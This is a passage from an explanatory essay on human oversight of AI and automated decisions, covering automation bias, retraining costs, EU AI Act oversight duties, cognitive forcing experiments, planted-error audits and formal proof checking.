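| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The employer in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, so it is not complacent. This can be the right choice. Even if people never regained any skill during a failure, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was out of action more than about 19% of the time. In the model people do retrain, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points. But someone whose case comes up on the first day of a failure faces a higher risk of a missed error than the average.

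Retraining also takes time. If new training takes four periods to work and people lose 10% of their skill each period, an organisation has to start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs. Gan and Gan calculate that guaranteeing at least 50% detection during any failure would raise costs by about 15% for an organisation that has the best checker and bears all the harm from its errors. These figures come from an invented example, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size in any real office.

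Some American laws set a minimum amount of practice. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming duty. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. These rules guarantee some practice, but not necessarily in the skill that automation replaces. In 2016 government auditors found that the Federal Aviation Administration lacked a good way to know how often pilots flew by hand.

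Employers can also reduce the supply of future overseers by hiring fewer beginners. At Anthropic, junior staff made up 14% of employees in technical departments in 2026, down from 21% in early 2025, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein argues that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. A single company can avoid this shortage by hiring people trained elsewhere, but only if other companies keep training them.

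### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

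Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. An employer could train its clerks about automation bias, give them full authority to override the program, and then set a quota of 400. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, but a court or regulator would have to decide how much is enough. The Act also does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, as Gan and Gan point out.

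Awareness of automation bias may also help only partly, as it did with Skitka's students. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen, did no better than individuals.

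These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the insurance clerk may see no change, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but does not mention claims for storm damage.

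### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an overseer with little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

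In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Arizona. The car's operator had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

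Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task to do alone. Research from Mackworth's onward had shown that people do such tasks badly, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away.

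Blame can encourage checking by making the overseer bear more of the loss from an error, but only if she has time to check more. Making a clerk with 72 seconds per claim personally liable for mistakes does not let her check more than 80 claims a day. She may start refusing doubtful claims unread if nobody blames her for wrong refusals. The insurer also has less reason to lower the quota if the blame falls on her.

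### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, as research on automation bias shows. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

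Cigna is a private company, but its defence of PxDx resembles the answer that Green describes. Cigna told the court that it had complied with its plans because doctors used the system. If the plans had openly allowed a computer to refuse claims, customers and regulators might have asked how accurate the computer was.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and reject the agency's case. Green does not conclude that governments should simply remove the overseer, but his proposal would move the burden of proof from the clerk, who has to find each error, to the organisation, which would have to show that clerks in her position can find them.

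There is still a good case for keeping rules that require a human overseer. Overseers do sometimes catch serious errors, as the staff of the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline did. They do best when they have their own evidence and the authority to act on it, and Article 26 at least requires the authority. A rule can also help people outside the organisation. The patients' lawsuit against Cigna survived in part because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was necessary. Without that promise, the 1.2 seconds might not have been grounds for this legal claim.

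Green's criticism is stronger against rules that require only that a person be present than against rules that require evidence of how many errors the person catches, because an employer can satisfy the first kind with a signature. Gathering that evidence takes time and may delay useful tools. Few insurers could run a trial as large as the Swedish one on mammograms, but an insurer could mix several hundred old claims with known answers into its clerks' ordinary work and count the errors they catch while working at their full quota.

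## What keeps people checking, and at what cost in time?

An insurer that has counted the errors its clerks miss still has to decide what to change. Under the checking rule, a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*, and the remedies act on different parts of that comparison. Warnings and training change the clerk's estimate of *p*, how often the program is wrong, and accountability makes her bear more of the loss, *L*. Having her decide before she sees the proposal is supposed to raise *d*, her chance of spotting an error. Planted errors raise *p* itself, audits select which outputs to check, and better displays or automatic tests lower *c* by making each check quicker.

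### Warnings and training

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a warning that takes seconds to read. In the study, 175 students sorted images of 60 tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI assistant gave correct recommendations for 50 of the samples and wrong ones for the other ten, which all had the same mixture of cells. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

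Students given no accuracy figure for the AI followed its wrong advice more often as the task went on. On the last five misleading samples, they made significantly more errors than students who had read "20% wrong", whose error rate had stayed steady. The "80% correct" group did not differ clearly from either. The "20% wrong" warning therefore seems to have kept students from becoming less careful, rather than making them more suspicious at the start.

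Afterwards, the students who were given no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, which was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates. So they knew roughly how often the AI failed and followed its errors anyway. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who had read a warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

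Training can explain more than a warning can. Students in Skitka's study who learned about omission and commission errors followed about a third fewer wrong recommendations. They had also received her "must verify" order, but that order had no clear effect on its own, so the explanation probably made the difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if prevention means eliminating the bias, but the reduction in Skitka's study was well worth a few minutes of explanation.

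These experiments measured the benefit within a single session, so they cannot show whether a clerk who takes a course in January will still be more careful in June.

### Practising with failures

People can also learn about a system's failures by experiencing some during training. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's life-support simulation, trainees who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during practice checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it could fail.

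Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried the same approach with missed alarms. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, who had all heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid did not announce two of ten faults for about half of the students, and the experimenter then told them how well they had found faults. For the others, it announced all ten.

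The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it, so experiencing one real failure had helped the first group about as much as practice had helped the second. Such practice is therefore most valuable where the first real failure could do serious harm.

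Practice with missed alarms did not prepare the students for other kinds of failure. The aid diagnosed the last fault wrongly, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The practice had taught students to check for faults when the aid gave no alarm, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more closely but did not check more when there was no alarm. An insurance clerk would need practice with both missed fraud warnings and wrong refusals.

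The practice took no extra time, because both groups trained for an hour. Afterwards, the students who had encountered failures in training looked up about 19 readings a minute in quiet periods, compared with 14 in the other group. In a job where each reading takes real effort, looking up a third more would add considerable work. The groups were small enough that one person could move the percentages by about ten points. If the effect of a failure fades as fast as it seemed to among the programmers who had just seen a failed test, people would need to repeat the practice often.

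### Accountability and selection

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable. Pilots already answer to passengers, employers and regulators for their decisions, so an experimenter's request may have added very little. The experiment also had only 25 pilots, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

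Holding people accountable takes time only because they check more. A clerk who is held accountable only for missed errors can protect herself by changing every proposal she doubts, including correct ones.

Employers could also choose overseers who are already sceptical of AI. In the annotation experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people with a low opinion of AI let fewer errors pass. The 1,554 participants whose opinions Beck and colleagues had not measured performed much like those who viewed AI favourably, so an employer who recruits without asking may get fairly trusting overseers. However, the sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and if employers did ask, applicants would soon learn which answers they wanted.

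### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think first, for example by requiring their own answer before showing them the automated one. The idea came to AI from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty conclusion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of the approach in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

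The table shows how people did at choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those meals. It did not clearly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals would by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that people with forcing did worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% correct compared with 72%. Forcing is therefore worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

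Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so the button may work as well as the wait and takes much less time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 claims would take 50 minutes of a clerk's day. Extra seconds also do not guarantee more thought. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants looked at each table of emissions for an average of 55 seconds, whether the answer was right or wrong.

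People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the other designs), and that difference could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

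Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Those who only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but not significantly fewer than participants who did neither exercise. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, those who only looked for assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than those who did neither exercise. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

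*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### The heart-sound trial

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a trial of forcing with a malfunctioning AI system. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

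The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer judged 52% of the sounds correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Individual scores varied so widely that a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in eleven such trials, so the result is weak evidence that requiring physicians to answer first does harm. But it gives no sign that the requirement helped, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole trial.

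The physicians who answered first kept their ability to classify the sounds. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that repeated disagreement made them doubt themselves.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable given the information the physicians had. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should usually side with the AI when they disagree. Forcing her to form her own opinion gives her no reason to prefer it to the AI's.

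Forcing may have worked better with the meals because the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised. When its suggestion was wrong, the list left out the main source of carbohydrate, and someone who had already studied the photograph could see what was missing. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict. This is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways, but it fits the evidence that explanations help mainly when they make an error easy to see.

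Physicians' first answers could also help detect a malfunctioning AI, though the trial did not use them this way. If the AI had been 96% accurate, the physician in the example would have disagreed with it about twice in ten cases. With an AI that is always wrong, she disagrees eight times in ten. If the AI were working properly, eight or more disagreements in a block of ten cases would happen only about once in 5,000 blocks. Yet only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Software that stored each physician's first answer and the AI's answer could count the disagreements and alert the hospital. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to notice a malfunction than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

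The trial does not report how long either group took, although classifying each sound twice must have added time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments might still be worthwhile because they could preserve diagnostic skill. That could be a better reason to use forcing than any immediate gain in accuracy for a hospital worried about what happened at the Polish colonoscopy centres.

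### Planted errors and spells of manual work

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so an employer can try making them more common. Airports do this with threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, it reveals that the item was not real. The screener gets practice and feedback, and the airport learns how many planted items she catches.

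In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in laboratory searches, and most failed. Short retraining periods worked, in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. People then kept a lower threshold for reporting targets when targets were rare again and feedback stopped. Because the retraining changed their threshold rather than their eyesight, it also led to more false alarms.

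Planting known errors among the claims saves the insurer money only if the extra real errors caught are worth more than the added checking and any added mistakes. Suppose a clerk opens all of 1,000 claims, of which ten are wrong, and catches 70% of the errors. The insurer adds 100 old claims with known errors, so that one claim in ten is now wrong, and her catch rate rises to 84%, as it did when people searched for tools in pictures. She then catches 8.4 real errors instead of 7. At €200 each, the extra catches are worth €280, while opening 100 more files at €2 each costs €200. The remaining €80 would be gone if she also wrongly changed a few more correct proposals.

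The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure her catch rate. If she catches 84 of the 100, her rate for errors of that kind is probably between 77% and 91%.

An insurer that plants only typing errors, which people in the annotation experiment caught most often, will overestimate how often its staff catch errors in general. It also has to remove every planted case before a customer is wrongly refused. And it has to tell staff how it will use the results, because clerks who think managers are planting errors to punish them may become very good at recognising the planted cases.

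Briefly handing an automated task back to people can also help them monitor the automation later. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants used a flight simulation with automated gauges for three half-hour sessions. Some managed the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated throughout.

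Ten minutes out of 90 is 11% of the working time, although the participants kept steering and managing fuel during those minutes. For a clerk, the equivalent would be deciding one claim in nine without seeing the program's proposal. This takes more time than a warning, but it gives her practice in the skill she needs when the program fails, and it produces independent answers to compare with the program's.

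### Auditing a sample

An audit checks some outputs afterward, usually with more time per case than the original overseer had. Suppose an insurer's program makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and auditors examine a random 5%. Those 500 decisions contain five errors on average. If the auditors detect 70% of the errors in their sample, they find about 3.5, and about 96 of the 100 wrong decisions go undetected.

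At €2 a check, the audit costs €1,000 and prevents about €700 in losses, so it does not pay for itself by correcting errors. The other €300 buys the insurer fairly rough information about the program's reliability. An auditor who finds four errors can conclude only that the true error rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.9%. A large change is easier to detect. If the error rate rose to 5%, the same audit would find 17 or 18 errors.

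Auditors, like the clerk, find more errors if they can pick out the risky cases. The table assumes that half of the 100 errors are among the 500 riskiest decisions, perhaps those involving unusual policies.

| Which 500 decisions the auditors examine | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| A random 500 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| The 500 riskiest | 35 | 65 |
| 400 of the riskiest and 100 others at random | 28 | 72 |

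Checking only the riskiest decisions finds ten times as many errors as a random audit in the same number of hours, but it provides no information about the other 9,500. The mixed audit finds seven fewer errors than checking only the riskiest decisions, but it includes a small sample of the rest. That sample of a hundred decisions is too small to measure a low error rate, but it would probably reveal a serious breakdown.

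An audit can do more than this if errors share a cause. If one error comes from an outdated deductible, for example, the insurer can correct the deductible and search its records for every other claim it affected. With three or four such discoveries, the insurer might correct dozens of errors. If each error is unrelated to the others, the insurer has to examine the remaining files one by one or accept the losses.

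### Making each check cheaper

Most of the remedies described so far require people to do more. A better display can let them do the same check in less time, as highlighted routes did in the maze studies and quoted passages did for the Los Angeles court. *AI Watchdog* cites another example, in which people checked an AI's data analysis more successfully when the system divided it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

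Once somebody has written an automatic test, a computer can apply it to every output with almost no further effort. An insurer could test whether each payment is within the policy limit and whether the same invoice number appears in two claims. The insurer then does not have to choose a sample, and the tests work equally well when staff are busy. But a test detects only the problems its author thought of, as the programmers who trusted the supplied tests discovered.

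In mathematics, a computer can check an entire argument. The author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A fluent argument with an invalid step might get past a tired reader, but the kernel rejects it at that step. In the checking rule, *d* is close to 1 for an invalid step, and the check takes almost none of a person's time.

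AI now writes proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. An expert who needed two days to read each of those would take 800 working days. Readers are still necessary. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

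Writing a formal proof used to take people so long that they rarely did it for new results. AI has cut much of that time, so the slow part is now the work that the proof checker leaves to people, above all confirming that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly two, like 11 and 13. If someone writes "at most two" and forgets to require that the two primes be different, the pair 11 and 11 qualifies, and the statement follows easily from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The checker would correctly accept a proof of this statement, even though it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

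A person therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on and any assumptions the proof makes. This is skilled work, and a single wrong word can matter. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can read them more closely than she could read thousands of lines of argument. She also has to judge whether the result is new and whether earlier work is credited, because a valid proof doesn't establish either.

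Little office work can be checked so completely. Engineers could prove that a claims program never pays more than the policy limit, because the payment and the limit are both numbers in a database. They could not prove that it pays only for storm damage, because no formal definition can determine whether the water in a photograph came through the roof or up from the river. With the first proof, a clerk would still have to look at the photograph, but she would not have to spend time comparing the payment with the limit.
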